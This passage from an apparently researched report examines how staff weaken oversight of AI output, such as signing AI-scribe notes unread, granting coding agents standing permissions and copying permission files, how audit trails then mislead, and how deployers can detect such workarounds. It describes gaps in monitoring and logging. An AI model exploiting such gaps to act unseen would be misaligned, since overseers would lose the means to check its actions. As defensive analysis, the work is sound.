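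Even so, an AI reviewer can be useful. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. A model can also find many of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), AI models spotted the security flaw in 70 of 89 pieces of insecure code they had written themselves. But all 89 were flawed, so the test doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag secure code.

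An AI reviewer may also do better than a person who barely reads the note. *One note in three* cites a supplier's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-drafted notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Asking a second AI therefore adds protection if the clinician still reads the note, but it replaces her check if she takes the two systems' agreement as a reason not to read it.

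### Which adaptations remove the most protection?

The next table ranks the adaptations by how much protection each would probably remove where it occurs, from most to least. No study has compared all eight, so the ranking is a judgement based on how many outputs one act leaves unchecked and what other checks remain. It doesn't account for how common each adaptation is.

| Rank | Adaptation | Protection left | What would show the prediction wrong |
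|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing permissions | No approval step for any covered action until someone withdraws the permission | Programmers with broad permissions stop as many dangerous actions as those who approve each one |
| 2 | Omitted review | None from the reviewer for that output | Reviewers catch as many errors after a long run of good drafts, or on a busy day, as at other times |
| 3 | Approving in batches | At best a quick look at each item | Reviewers catch as many errors in large batches as in single items |
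| 4 | Reading the AI's summary | Only errors that show in the summary | Reviewers given a summary find as many errors in the source as those without one |
| 5 | Asking a second AI | Errors that the second AI can detect | The two systems' joint misses are close to the product of their separate miss rates |
| 6 | Second reviewer confirms without looking | The first reviewer's check | Second reviewers catch as many errors when they can see the first approval as when they can't |
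| 7 | Silencing warnings | Ordinary reading without a prompt to look closely | Staff keep responding to true warnings even when most warnings are false |
| 8 | Signing first, reading later | A full review, if it happens before anyone uses the output | Staff who sign early nearly always correct errors before anyone acts on them |

The first-place ranking can be disputed. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users of Claude Code let it act automatically more often but also interrupted it more often. These users may have switched from approving each action to supervising the work as a whole, which could work better than clicking through hundreds of requests. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, however, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended more often to approve actions without close review, and did not report using more safeguards.

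The order of the middle rows is also uncertain. A physician who reads twenty notes in a quiet hour may check them better than one who hurries through each note between patients, although she will remember the earlier consultations less well. If so, batch approval should rank much lower.

Adaptations can also combine. Suppose a physician signs a draft unread because a colleague must co-sign it, and the colleague co-signs it unread because the physician has already signed. Every error in the draft then gets through with two signatures.

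## Which adaptations leave a misleading audit trail?

When two physicians sign a draft that neither has read, the audit trail shows two signatures and looks better than if one physician had read it carefully and signed alone. Other adaptations leave an obvious gap in the record, and some leave no trace. These differences matter to a manager or auditor who has only the record to tell whether anyone checked.

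### Three states of the record

| State of the record | Hospital example | AI counterpart | What a manager may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap | A drug charted without a scan | A command that ran with no approval logged | Somebody skipped a step |
| A complete record of a check that did not happen | A ticked checklist item that the team never discussed | A signature on an unread note | The check took place |
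| No record, because the work happened elsewhere | A nurse's private task sheet | A question typed into a chatbot on a personal phone | Nothing |

Most of the adaptations that weaken checks of AI output produce a complete but false record, because a signature looks the same whether or not anyone read the note. With standing permissions, a manager can see that nobody approved a command, but only if the software logs approvals as well as commands.

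A false record probably misleads managers more than a gap or a missing record does. A gap can prompt a manager to ask what happened, even if the reason entered beside it is as vague as "would not scan", whereas a complete entry gives nobody a reason to ask and raises the compliance rate that the manager relies on. Surgical checklists allow a partial test of this, because researchers have compared the records with what happened in the operating theatre.

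### Ticked checklists

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre, and each time goes through a list of items aloud. Someone then records that the team covered them.

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) studied a children's hospital that reported excellent compliance. According to a later review, *Effectiveness and meaningful use of paediatric surgical safety checklists* (Lagoo, Lopushinsky and colleagues, 2017), the team had completed more than half of the items in only 4 of 142 audits. Staff were unsure who should do what, and when, so they probably missed some items out of confusion rather than as a deliberate workaround.

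Other hospitals had similar gaps. For *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017) observed operations at 11 hospitals and saw staff complete 27% of checklist items, while the medical records showed 86% completed. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) found 100% compliance in their own institution's notes but 3.5% in the theatre. Hospitals that suspect a problem may be more likely to make such comparisons, so the typical gap could be smaller.

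The figures that reach senior managers can be inflated further. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist* reports that health facilities in Ethiopia said 81% of their checklists were complete, but an audit of patient charts at 172 facilities found that 60.8% were. The auditors compared the reports only with the charts, which may also have overstated what the teams did.

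Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot*, provide the most detail. They used video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one Danish theatre, and counted an item as done if someone said it aloud at the right time. The local checklist had 28 items and appeared only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticked the boxes for the whole team. On average, the recordings showed 47% of items done and the electronic record showed 89%. The averages hide large differences between items:

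| Item | Operations in which staff did it aloud at the right time | Operations in which the record showed it as done |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the patient's identity before the anaesthetic | 45 | 39 |
| Risk that the patient will inhale stomach contents | 30 | 31 |
| Counting needles, instruments and sponges | 15 | 42 |
| Introducing the team | 3 | 43 |
| Confirming the patient's position | 0 | 43 |
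| Holding the final pause at all | 36 | 42 |

Many of the ticks that look false were partly accurate. Staff counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, but often too early to meet the researchers' definition. They also tested the anaesthesia machine without announcing it. The 47% figure therefore understates how many checks took place, though a silent check does not inform the rest of the team, which is part of the checklist's purpose. The ticks for the final pause are harder to explain this way, because in at least six operations the record showed a pause where the researchers found none.

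### How much can a manager learn from a tick?

For the risk of inhaling stomach contents, the record and the video agreed in only 26 of the 45 operations. The totals nearly matched, with 31 ticks and 30 discussions, so a manager comparing them would conclude that the record was accurate. But the record was almost useless for judging any particular operation. The published counts imply that the team discussed the risk in 21 of the 31 operations where the nurse ticked the item (68%) and in 9 of the 14 where the nurse didn't (64%).

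This result weakens the argument that a gap is less misleading than a complete entry. In this theatre, gaps could be wrong too, since the record lacked an identity check for six operations in which the team had confirmed the patient's identity.

However, if a team did an identity check but didn't record it, a manager who asks about the gap will soon learn that it was done, whereas a tick for a check that never happened gives the manager no reason to ask. Brown and colleagues conclude that hospitals relying only on audits of the notes can remain unaware of serious safety problems. The case against false records therefore depends mainly on how managers respond to them, which remains an inference because these studies compared records with events and did not measure what managers believed.

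A signature on an AI-drafted note has much the same weakness as a tick on a checklist. Turley and Brindle (2026) point out in *Mining the Gap* that the person who reports checklist compliance usually belongs to the team under review and may feel pressure to report good results. A physician who signs a draft is the only person who checks it and the only person who reports the check. Her review is also silent. Researchers could hear whether a surgical team discussed a checklist item, but a video of a physician looking at a screen would not show whether she noticed the dose.

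### When the log has the wrong name

An audit trail can also record an action correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and consulted 19 security and IT specialists. They found that staff often shared logins or kept sessions open. Entire hospital units used one password for a medical device and taped the password to it. At one hospital, clinicians put polystyrene cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the sessions open.

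Staff had practical reasons for sharing login sessions. One physician's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and each new login took about a minute. He estimated that he lost almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day to logging in. Some clinicians left their session open for the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training.

If a nurse records a drug in a session that her colleague opened, the log will show the colleague's name. A large city hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on each death certificate, but the scanner could recognise only one doctor's thumbs. That doctor signed every certificate, whoever had treated the patient, and each one would have looked properly authenticated.

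Shared credentials also make it harder to tell a workaround from fraud. Koppel, Smith and colleagues mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. A log that shows only the PIN's owner would attribute those reports to the physician, just as it would an entry made by a helpful colleague using the same PIN. The study shows how a log comes to have the wrong name, but gives no rates for any of these practices.

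Coding agents could create the same problem without anyone sharing a password. An agent often runs commands through the programmer's account. Suppose she has given it permission to run commands without asking each time, and it deletes a database table. If the log stores only the account name, the deletion will be recorded as hers, although the agent chose the command and she never saw it. This is a prediction by analogy, and it depends on what the product logs.

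An employer may want the audit trail to show the programmer's name because it holds her responsible for what the agent does. But an investigator also needs to know who chose the action and whether anyone approved it. When someone in a hospital has used a colleague's session, the investigator can at least ask the staff who were on duty. Investigating an agent's action requires a record of its session, including the instructions it received and the permissions that applied at the time.

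### Copied text and lost origins

Unclear authorship was a problem in clinical notes well before AI scribes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60,127 daily notes from the intensive care unit of an American academic hospital. In notes by residents (physicians still in training), the share of copied text rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated themselves fell from 18% to 9%. Templates supplied the rest.

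One reviewer then examined the copied text in 173 notes by residents from 2022. In 79 of the notes (46%), some of that text came from another author. In 18, the entire physical examination was copied from another author. Those residents may well have examined the patient and found nothing new, but a later reader can't tell whether the note describes the resident's own examination or an earlier one by someone else.

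The reviewer compared the copied text with orders, medication records and scan reports, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). Of these, 61% were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Not all of the errors can be blamed on copying. Outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, but omissions and other false statements did not, so a resident who typed the whole note might also have left out the antibiotic.

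Clinicians know about the risk. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, some admitted forgetting to update text they had copied, especially in hectic settings. One senior physician said that staff should sign only their own work. A clinician who uses an AI scribe cannot meet this standard because the scribe drafts the note, but her signature can still show that she takes responsibility for it.

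Grattan and colleagues could trace the copied text because the hospital's software stored the source of every character. Few readers of a note will look at that data. The data would also be less useful for text from an unapproved AI tool, because the software could probably show only that someone pasted the text, not which program wrote it.

### Unapproved AI use by clinicians

The better evidence on what clinicians do with unapproved tools comes from a peer-reviewed study, *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026). In it, 357 physicians answered open questions about AI at work, and the researchers were surprised that many answers described unapproved tools. The physicians mainly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts and on their own devices.

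Some physicians asked an AI tool for possible diagnoses when symptoms were puzzling or a condition was rare. One had entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results after removing identifying details. Another gave it complex radiology reports and had it write letters that patients could understand. Several physicians had built their own tools. Petersson and colleagues interpret this as a response to gaps in the approved systems, which fits the hospital evidence on workarounds.

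The study included only physicians who already used AI at work, so it can't show how common such use is. The answers date from December 2023 and January 2024, and the tools and hospitals' rules have changed a lot since then.

A newer survey does give percentages, but it comes from Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools to healthcare organisations. The company surveyed 518 healthcare professionals and administrators in December 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 17% had used an unauthorised tool and about 40% had encountered one in their organisation. The headline's 57% appears to be the sum of the two. One in ten respondents had used such a tool for direct patient care. In its report, Wolters Kluwer advises leaders to find "enterprise-level tools" that meet the same needs, which is the kind of product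 it sells. However, the true rate of use could be higher than 17%, because people may be reluctant to admit to breaking a rule.

If a physician uses an unapproved chatbot on her phone to ask about a diagnosis and then makes up her own mind, the hospital has no record of the question or the answer. This may be no worse than asking a colleague in the corridor, which also leaves no record. Staff have long kept some information outside the official system. Koppel, Smith and colleagues describe doctors' "shadow notes" and a sheet of tasks that nurses called their "brain". One nurse said the sheet sometimes held things nobody would want in the formal record.

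If the physician pastes the chatbot's text into a patient letter, however, the hospital's record is no longer missing but misleading, because it holds a complete letter under her name with no sign that AI wrote it. The EU's requirement to keep logs will not help much, since it covers only logs under the deployer's control, which excludes those in a physician's personal account.

This is also the best objection to the view that false records mislead managers most. A manager can send someone to watch how clinicians review notes from an approved scribe. But she may not think to look for a tool she has never heard of, and she could take a tidy log from the approved scribe as evidence that she knows about all the AI in the building. Missing records could therefore mislead her more than false ones where unapproved use is common. If staff mostly use the approved tool, false signatures are probably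 the greater problem, because they affect the figures she uses to judge that tool.

### What happens to an error after the note is signed?

An error in the record can also mislead the next clinician. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers focus too much on the quality of a scribe's first draft and should track errors after the clinician signs the draft.

Suppose a patient mentions that she gets breathless on the stairs and that she takes 5 mg of a blood thinner twice a day. The scribe leaves out the breathlessness and writes 2.5 mg. The physician signs the note. A colleague copies the medication list into the next note, and a referral letter repeats it. A specialist reads the letter and does not know that breathlessness ever came up. Another AI tool then summarises the record before her next appointment, using the notes as its source. Researchers have measured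 some of these steps much better than others:

| Step | What happens to the error | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation to draft | The scribe introduces it | Error rates in drafts, which vary widely with the definition of an error |
| Draft to signed note | The physician fails to correct it | How much physicians edit, and how many planted errors they miss in simulated patient messages |
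| Signed note to later notes | Colleagues copy it | How much text physicians copy, and how many errors the copied text contains, but not how many came from a scribe |
| Notes to orders and treatment | A clinician acts on it | Sorin and Klang leave this to future studies |
| Notes to other AI tools | A summary or a billing code repeats it | Sorin and Klang leave this to future studies |

The existing figures don't give a reliable estimate of how many signed notes contain a dangerous error. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 5.3% of scribe drafts as containing an error that could cause serious harm, and physicians in the simulation of patient messages missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.5% of signed notes, but that may be too high because the second figure comes from replies to written messages. A physician reviewing a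 scribe's note was at the consultation and may remember the right dose, so she could catch more errors.

Copying can make a wrong dose look better supported than it is. A clinician who finds 2.5 mg in four notes may take them as four confirmations, when three are copies of the first. Still, a wrong dose often conflicts with something else, such as the prescription or the label on the patient's own tablets, and a pharmacist may notice.

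The missing breathlessness is harder to recover because nothing in the note shows the omission. In the intensive care unit, the reviewer found the missing antibiotic only because the hospital had a separate record of the order. A symptom the patient mentioned once may have no separate record unless the clinic kept the audio or transcript.

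## How do workarounds spread through an organisation?

When a manager discovers that a physician signs AI-drafted notes without reading them, many of that physician's colleagues may already be doing the same. They may have learned the habit from one another, or each may have started independently because they all had full schedules and had seen a long run of good drafts. The remedy depends on the cause. If the habit spread from one team, the manager can concentrate on that team. If the schedule is the cause, others will start skipping the review however well she retrains those who already do.

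### How a deviation becomes normal

The best-known account is the normalisation of deviance, a term the American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster. ASHRM's *Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare* (2021), a tip sheet from an association of healthcare risk managers, quotes her description of people so accustomed to a deviation that they no longer consider it one. Seven astronauts died when a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed on a cold morning. Engineers had already found hot gas eroding these seals on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle came back safely. When they found more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. *Out of this world*, an article on what surgeons can learn from NASA, also attributes this acceptance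 to the lack of immediate bad consequences.

In Vaughan's account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's own procedures for accepting risk, so they weren't strictly working around anything. But the same reasoning could apply to a physician who signs a note unread, hears of no harm, and then sees signing the next one unread as less of a departure.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, used the term practical drift to explain how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Headquarters writes rules to coordinate several units, and each unit adjusts the ones it finds awkward to suit its own work. This is usually harmless because the units seldom depend closely on one another. When they eventually do, each acts as if the others still followed the written rules. In Iraq, the helicopters and the fighters were on different radio frequencies.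 Oversight of an AI scribe could fail in a similar way if the supplier and the clinicians each relax their checks and rely on the other's.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as moving within three limits. Beyond the first, the organisation loses too much money; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers ask for efficiency, which moves work away from the first limit, and staff save effort, which moves it away from the second. Together they push work towards the third, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it. One of Rasmussen's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people responsible for schedules, loading and the harbour had each made decisions that seemed sensible within their own jobs.

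René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, and his colleagues applied this idea to healthcare. They described how staff under pressure begin to depart from a procedure in small ways. Managers tolerate these departures because they save time or help patients. The departures become routine and people stop noticing them, while a few individuals stray much further from the procedure. The practice may then stabilise, move back towards the rules or progress to harm. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a paper on community pharmacies, uses the word "migration" for the movement of routine work towards or across safety limits. Amalberti and his colleagues thought that organisations could manage violations but never eliminate them.

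Researchers often group these accounts as "drift", but not all of them require people to copy one another. Vaughan's account explains why a group keeps accepting a deviation, while in Snook's, units can drift separately. The pressures Rasmussen describes would have the same effect on workers who had never met. A slow rise in workarounds across a hospital is therefore evidence of drift, but it doesn't necessarily mean that staff are copying one another.

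### What newcomers learn from colleagues

The argument that workarounds spread by imitation is strongest for people joining an established group. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, borrows from research on corruption in business three stages by which rule-breaking becomes normal. In institutionalisation, newcomers see respected colleagues break a rule and hear that this is how things work. In socialisation, the group rewards those who join in and penalises those who don't. In rationalisation, people justify the practice as acceptable or even necessary.

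One of Banja's examples came from a physician who, as a medical student, had watched a surgeon accidentally touch his face mask with the tip of an instrument and carry on operating with it. Nobody offered a sterile replacement. When it happened again, the student asked a nurse about it, who excused it by saying they would give the patient plenty of antibiotics. The patient recovered well, so the student saw no harm come of the breach of sterile procedure.

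Experienced staff can adapt in the same way. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, includes a second-hand account of a clinician who found the procedure for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than in his previous workplaces. He said people come to accept it after a while. Colleagues who disapprove may say nothing. Banja cites a study of more than 1,700 healthcare professionals that found confronting people about problems such as rule-breaking was "between difficult and impossible".

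Debono and colleagues found several studies in which nurses passed workarounds on informally, particularly from senior to junior staff. *The Social Construction of Workarounds* (2018) argues that co-workers and group norms can produce a "workaround climate". Wolf, Bartelheimer and Beverungen studied nine workarounds in three organisations for *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms for Restructuring and Redesigning Organizations* (2020). They concluded that a workaround starts as one person's temporary fix and can spread if co-workers see it or hear about it.

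Some workarounds need two people, so they can only spread through contact between staff. In a neonatal unit that Banja describes, a second nurse was supposed to enter her password to confirm that she had watched a colleague throw away leftover medicine. The nurses shared their passwords so that they did not have to interrupt each other. A phlebotomist in another neonatal unit, however, could easily have thought of her workaround by herself. She tore the fingertip off her glove so that she could feel babies' veins. Staff can also sign a note unread without anyone's help. A second reviewer who approves work without looking may act alone too, but an agreement to approve each other's work needs two people.

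Newcomers who learn a workaround as the normal procedure may not know that they are breaking a rule. They may therefore need training, while the people on the same ward who started the workaround may require a different response.

Groups can also reject a workaround. The University of Groningen's *digital workarounds compliance with the technology or with organizational policy* (2026) gives the example of a physician who enters a random billing code to get on with a consultation and never corrects it, so the hospital doesn't receive the right payment. Colleagues often responded together to harmful workarounds like this, for example by agreeing on a better one and enforcing it. This probably depends on colleagues noticing the harm, and they would notice incorrect payments sooner than a symptom left out of an unread note.

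### How easily people invent workarounds alone

Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025), in *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, show that people can devise workarounds without an example to follow. Working in individual sessions, fifteen people entered records into three simple applications, for grading students, registering staff and signing people up for a conference. Of the 26 records for each application, 15 did not fit the form. For example, a student might have 105 points where the form allowed 100, or an employee might have three phone numbers for one box. The instructions did not mention workarounds.

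The participants tried to work around the problem in all but 22 of the 675 awkward records. They changed the data, left some of it out, used a box for something other than its purpose or explained the problem in a comment field. The type of problem was moderately associated with the type of solution (Cramér's V of 0.283, on a scale from 0 to 1), so people tended to choose similar fixes for similar problems without seeing each other's work.

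Inventing a workaround on one's own was probably easier in the experiment than it is in a hospital. Most participants had a background in computing, no patient could come to harm, and the forms often gave participants no proper way to enter the data. The experiment shows that people can invent workarounds independently, but not how often they do so when they could learn one from a colleague.

Some hospital evidence also suggests that workarounds can have shared causes. Debono and colleagues cite studies in which nurses on long-term wards more often skipped the identity check or scanned a wristband barcode that was not on the patient. These nurses knew their patients well, so each may have independently found the check pointless.

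*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* reports a survey in which nurses at two well-regarded children's hospitals described their own violations of medication procedures. Violation levels were similar at both hospitals but differed between types of unit. The similarity favours causes in the work itself, because nurses in different hospitals have less opportunity to copy one another. For routine work, the units differed in violations of the patient identity check, but not in matching the drug to the medication record or in documentation. This also favours causes in the work, because a general culture of rule-breaking in some units should have affected all three steps, although colleagues in a unit could still have taught one another to skip the identity check. The data are self-reports, and failing to find a difference between two hospitals is weak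 evidence that there was none.

### Thirteen years of data from one hospital

Few studies follow workarounds for long enough to see them start and spread. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, Van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) used 13 years of process data from a large university teaching hospital to track how often staff used each of ten workarounds. Use remained stable for some workarounds and changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously for others, and a workaround could move between these patterns. The researchers also searched historical documents for incidents that had influenced how often staff used them.

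They concluded that workers seem to adopt a workaround individually, when they need it, rather than collectively after one person discovers it. This contradicts earlier theories, including Wolf and colleagues'. An earlier research plan, van der Waal's *WAM!* (2022), had raised the possibility that staff might instead share an effective workaround until it became more common than the official procedure.

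The sudden changes are hard to explain if deviation always builds up gradually. They fit a shared cause better, such as new software or a new rule, particularly if a dated document describes the change. But the evidence for individual adoption is weaker than the length of the study might suggest. Process data can show that a nurse first used a workaround in March, but not that a colleague had told her about it in January and she didn't need it until March. In that case, she would have learned the workaround by imitation but started using it when she needed it.

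Workarounds that one person performs at a computer are also easier to find in process data. In such a log, each confirmation made with the neonatal nurses' passwords would look like two people following the rule. A study that relies on logs could therefore miss some of the workarounds that depend most on other people.

Even identifying who used a workaround can be difficult. In van der Waal's earlier work, an emergency department's data showed some patients first seeing a physician several days after they arrived. An expert explained that physicians had sometimes forgotten to mark the file, and administrative staff had updated it later. Anyone tracing the practice's spread from the timestamps alone might have looked for slow physicians. The 13-year study covers one hospital and ten workarounds, so it gives strong reason to doubt that imitation is the usual explanation but is weaker evidence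 that people rarely copy.

### How to tell imitation from a shared cause

The two explanations predict different patterns over time. Suppose a software update creates an obstacle for 100 operators. If they respond separately, and each one who has not yet started using a workaround has a 20% chance of starting in any week, the number of users rises fastest at the beginning. If one operator starts and the rest copy, growth is slow at first because the others have few people to learn from. In the table's last column, the number of new users each week is 0.8 times the number of current users, multiplied by the share who have not yet started. Both sets of numbers are invented.

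| Weeks after the update | Users if each responds separately | Users if they copy one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 3 |
| 4 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 74 | 28 |
| 8 | 83 | 65 |
| 10 | 89 | 94 |

After ten weeks, a manager who counted users would find nearly the same number in both cases. She would need the earlier counts and some idea of who worked with whom to tell the two cases apart. The next table gives four comparisons she could make.

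| Comparison | Pattern if the cause is shared | Pattern if people copy | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards that received an update together | Use rises in all of them at about the same time | Use rises in one team, then among people who work with it | One message can teach a shortcut to every ward in a day |
| Wards that received it on different dates | Each rise follows that ward's own update | Each rise follows contact with earlier users | Neighbouring wards may get the update one after another |
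| Staff who rotate between wards | Existing staff don't change when a user joins them | Existing staff start soon after a user joins them | The user may arrive just as the ward gets busier |
| The period after somebody removes the obstacle | Use falls | Use continues among people who regard it as normal | Habit can keep it going without any influence from colleagues |

If several people in one team use the same workaround, that is weak evidence that they copied each other, since they also share a manager, a workload and often the same patients. Comparing a ward before and after a user of the workaround rotates onto it gives better evidence, because the ward otherwise stays much the same. If use of the workaround rises on several wards soon after experienced users arrive, but not after other staff arrive, copying becomes the more likely explanation.

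Both processes can operate together. An update might lead a few people to find a workaround separately, and the rest might then learn it from them. Use of the workaround would then rise sharply just after the update and grow more slowly afterwards, along team lines.

### Copied settings and model updates

A nurse who learns a workaround by watching a colleague has to perform it herself, and may change it or use it only in certain cases. Settings for an AI tool can spread without anyone else learning or repeating them. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, can read permission rules from a file in the project's folder, which a team can store alongside its code. If one programmer adds a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking, her colleagues can receive it with the next version of the project. They may never open the file or realise that the agent has stopped asking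 for permission, so the rule can apply to them without their having chosen it.

People may copy a setting without knowing why it was chosen, so a permission that was safe on one project may be dangerous on another that has access to a live database. Saved prompts carry a similar risk. Suppose a physician who always performs a full examination tells her AI scribe to record normal findings unless she mentions something unusual. A colleague who copies the prompt but examines patients less thoroughly could sign notes recording examinations that never took place.

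Shared files also make the timing test less reliable, because a single shared rule can take effect for a whole team on the same day. This looks like a common response to an update but comes from one person's decision. The wording of rules can help identify copying. If many programmers have the same long rule, including the same outdated folder name, they probably copied it. A common short rule is weaker evidence, because clicking "don't ask again" may create identical text for people who have never met.

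Researchers don't appear to have measured how often teams share permission rules or prompts in this way. The growth in permission rules among Claude Code users could come from shared files, from individuals tired of similar requests, or from both. The spread of workarounds through copied settings is therefore a prediction based on how the tools work, but it is plausible because settings are easy to copy.

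Workarounds can spread without staff copying one another. If a model update makes an agent ask permission more often, programmers in unconnected teams may loosen their permission rules within days. But an update that changes only the rate of silent errors gives staff nothing obvious to react to. Clinicians might instead start signing drafts without reading them after a certain number have looked right. If that number were 300, a clinician with 20 drafts a day would reach it in 15 working days and one with 5 a day in 60, so the habit would spread gradually through the clinic. To check for this, a deployer could compare how carefully clinicians review after the same number of drafts, instead of on the same date.

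Imitation may also matter less for skipped reviews because colleagues can't easily see them, whereas the whole ward can see barcodes on a nurse's sleeve. *‘Broken hospital windows’* (Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite, 2018) discusses whether visible disorder in hospitals encourages further violations, as some criminologists believe it does in neighbourhoods, and says that studies in hospitals may be needed. Even if the theory holds for hospitals, it would apply better to passwords taped to monitors than to unread notes. The habit could still spread through conversation, because clinicians can tell one another that they have stopped reading the drafts.

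### What managers reward

Debono and colleagues found that workarounds persist where organisations emphasise efficiency and expect staff to solve problems themselves, and that personnel practices can reinforce these workarounds. Managers can spread a shortcut without recommending it. If they praise the physician who finishes her notes first and never ask how she does it, her colleagues may conclude that the shortcut is acceptable.

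A manager can also spread a shortcut by basing the schedule on past review times. Suppose each physician signs 20 notes a day. Half of them spend four minutes reviewing each note, or 80 minutes a day, and the other half skim each note for one minute, or 20 minutes a day. The average is 50 minutes, so the manager allows everyone 50 minutes. If the careful physicians cut their reviews to fit, the average falls to 35 minutes. If she then allows 35 minutes and they adjust again, it falls to 27.5. The careful physicians move closer to skimming with each revision, although they haven't copied anyone and the manager has only tried to plan from accurate data.

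These figures are invented, and real physicians might work late instead of cutting their reviews. But the example shows how the two explanations can reinforce each other. Some people's shortcuts change the schedule, which then becomes a shared cause for everybody else. Rotation data would not show this, because the influence passes through the schedule instead of from person to person.

Senior managers may not hear about the problem in time to stop it. Banja describes supervisors who know about violations but fear that reporting them would make their unit look bad, so the information is toned down as it moves up. Some administrators also see the harm from correcting a violation as certain and the possible disaster as remote. Banja's example is a hospital that tolerates the misconduct of its only neurosurgeon because he might leave. A clinic that already relies on the time an AI scribe saves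 would have a similar reason not to ask how much of that time comes from skipped reviews.

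## How could a deployer detect workarounds early?

A clinic that relies on the time an AI scribe saves can find out how much of that time comes from staff skipping reviews. It can search its event logs, plant known errors in the scribe's drafts, watch and interview staff, or ask them to report problems. Each method misses something that another can find.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
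|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Time-stamped records that link each action to a case and a person | Unusual speed, order, repetition or division of work | Anything staff do outside the system, and anything nearly everyone does |
| Planted errors | A safe way to insert errors and remove them again | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Why they miss the rest |
| Observation and interviews | Trained observers, staff time and some trust | Paper notes, private tools and people's reasons | How staff work when nobody is watching |
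| Staff reports | A channel that staff believe is safe | Obstacles and visible failures | Silent failures, and habits people don't want to admit |

The best time to start looking for workarounds is the first few weeks of deployment, while most staff still follow the procedure. Later, a workaround may be so common that it no longer looks unusual.

### Searching the log

The usual way to check an event log is to compare each case with the official procedure. Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, show how this can mislead. A Dutch hospital required nurses to screen patients for malnutrition after admission, but staff screened some patients between arrival and formal admission. A manager who counted only screenings after admission would have concluded that nobody had screened these patients.

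Beerepoot and colleagues first identified 51 workarounds through observation and interviews at five healthcare organisations. They then worked with staff at a sixth, a hospital, to choose eight that seemed likely to appear in its data, and found signs of all eight there. Because they chose workarounds that were likely to appear, the study doesn't show what share of workarounds a log can reveal.

One of the eight concerned vital signs, such as heart rate. Nurses had to measure these before the doctor visited at 9 a.m. and enter them in the computer straight away. The log showed that nurses entered some measurements at 11:04 but recorded them as taken at 8:00. Nurses explained that they were rushed before the visit and that the ward had too few portable computers at that hour. The log gave weaker evidence about one-time drug orders, which nurses could place themselves in an emergency. Some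 nurses did so when a physician was merely unavailable. The researchers couldn't tell from the log which orders were emergencies, so they looked for wards where nurses placed these orders unusually often.

This approach finds workarounds that somebody already knows about. SWORD (Semi-automated WORkaround Detection) is a framework for finding unknown ones. *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview* (van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 patterns in a log that could indicate a workaround. Eight concern the sequence of work, three the data, five the people involved and six the timing. For example, one person may have recorded two steps that should involve two people, or staff may have typed information into a comment box when the form has a dedicated field for it. An analyst can use 13 of the patterns without knowing how the department works, but the other nine require specific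 knowledge, such as a rule that emergency patients must have two pain scores before they leave.

For most of the 13 patterns, the software ranks cases by how many standard deviations they lie from the average, with the most unusual first. In the cases at the top of one list, a physician apparently first saw the patient after about 71 hours, compared with an average of 36 minutes. An unusual case may not be a workaround, so the analyst then shows the list to an expert who knows the work.

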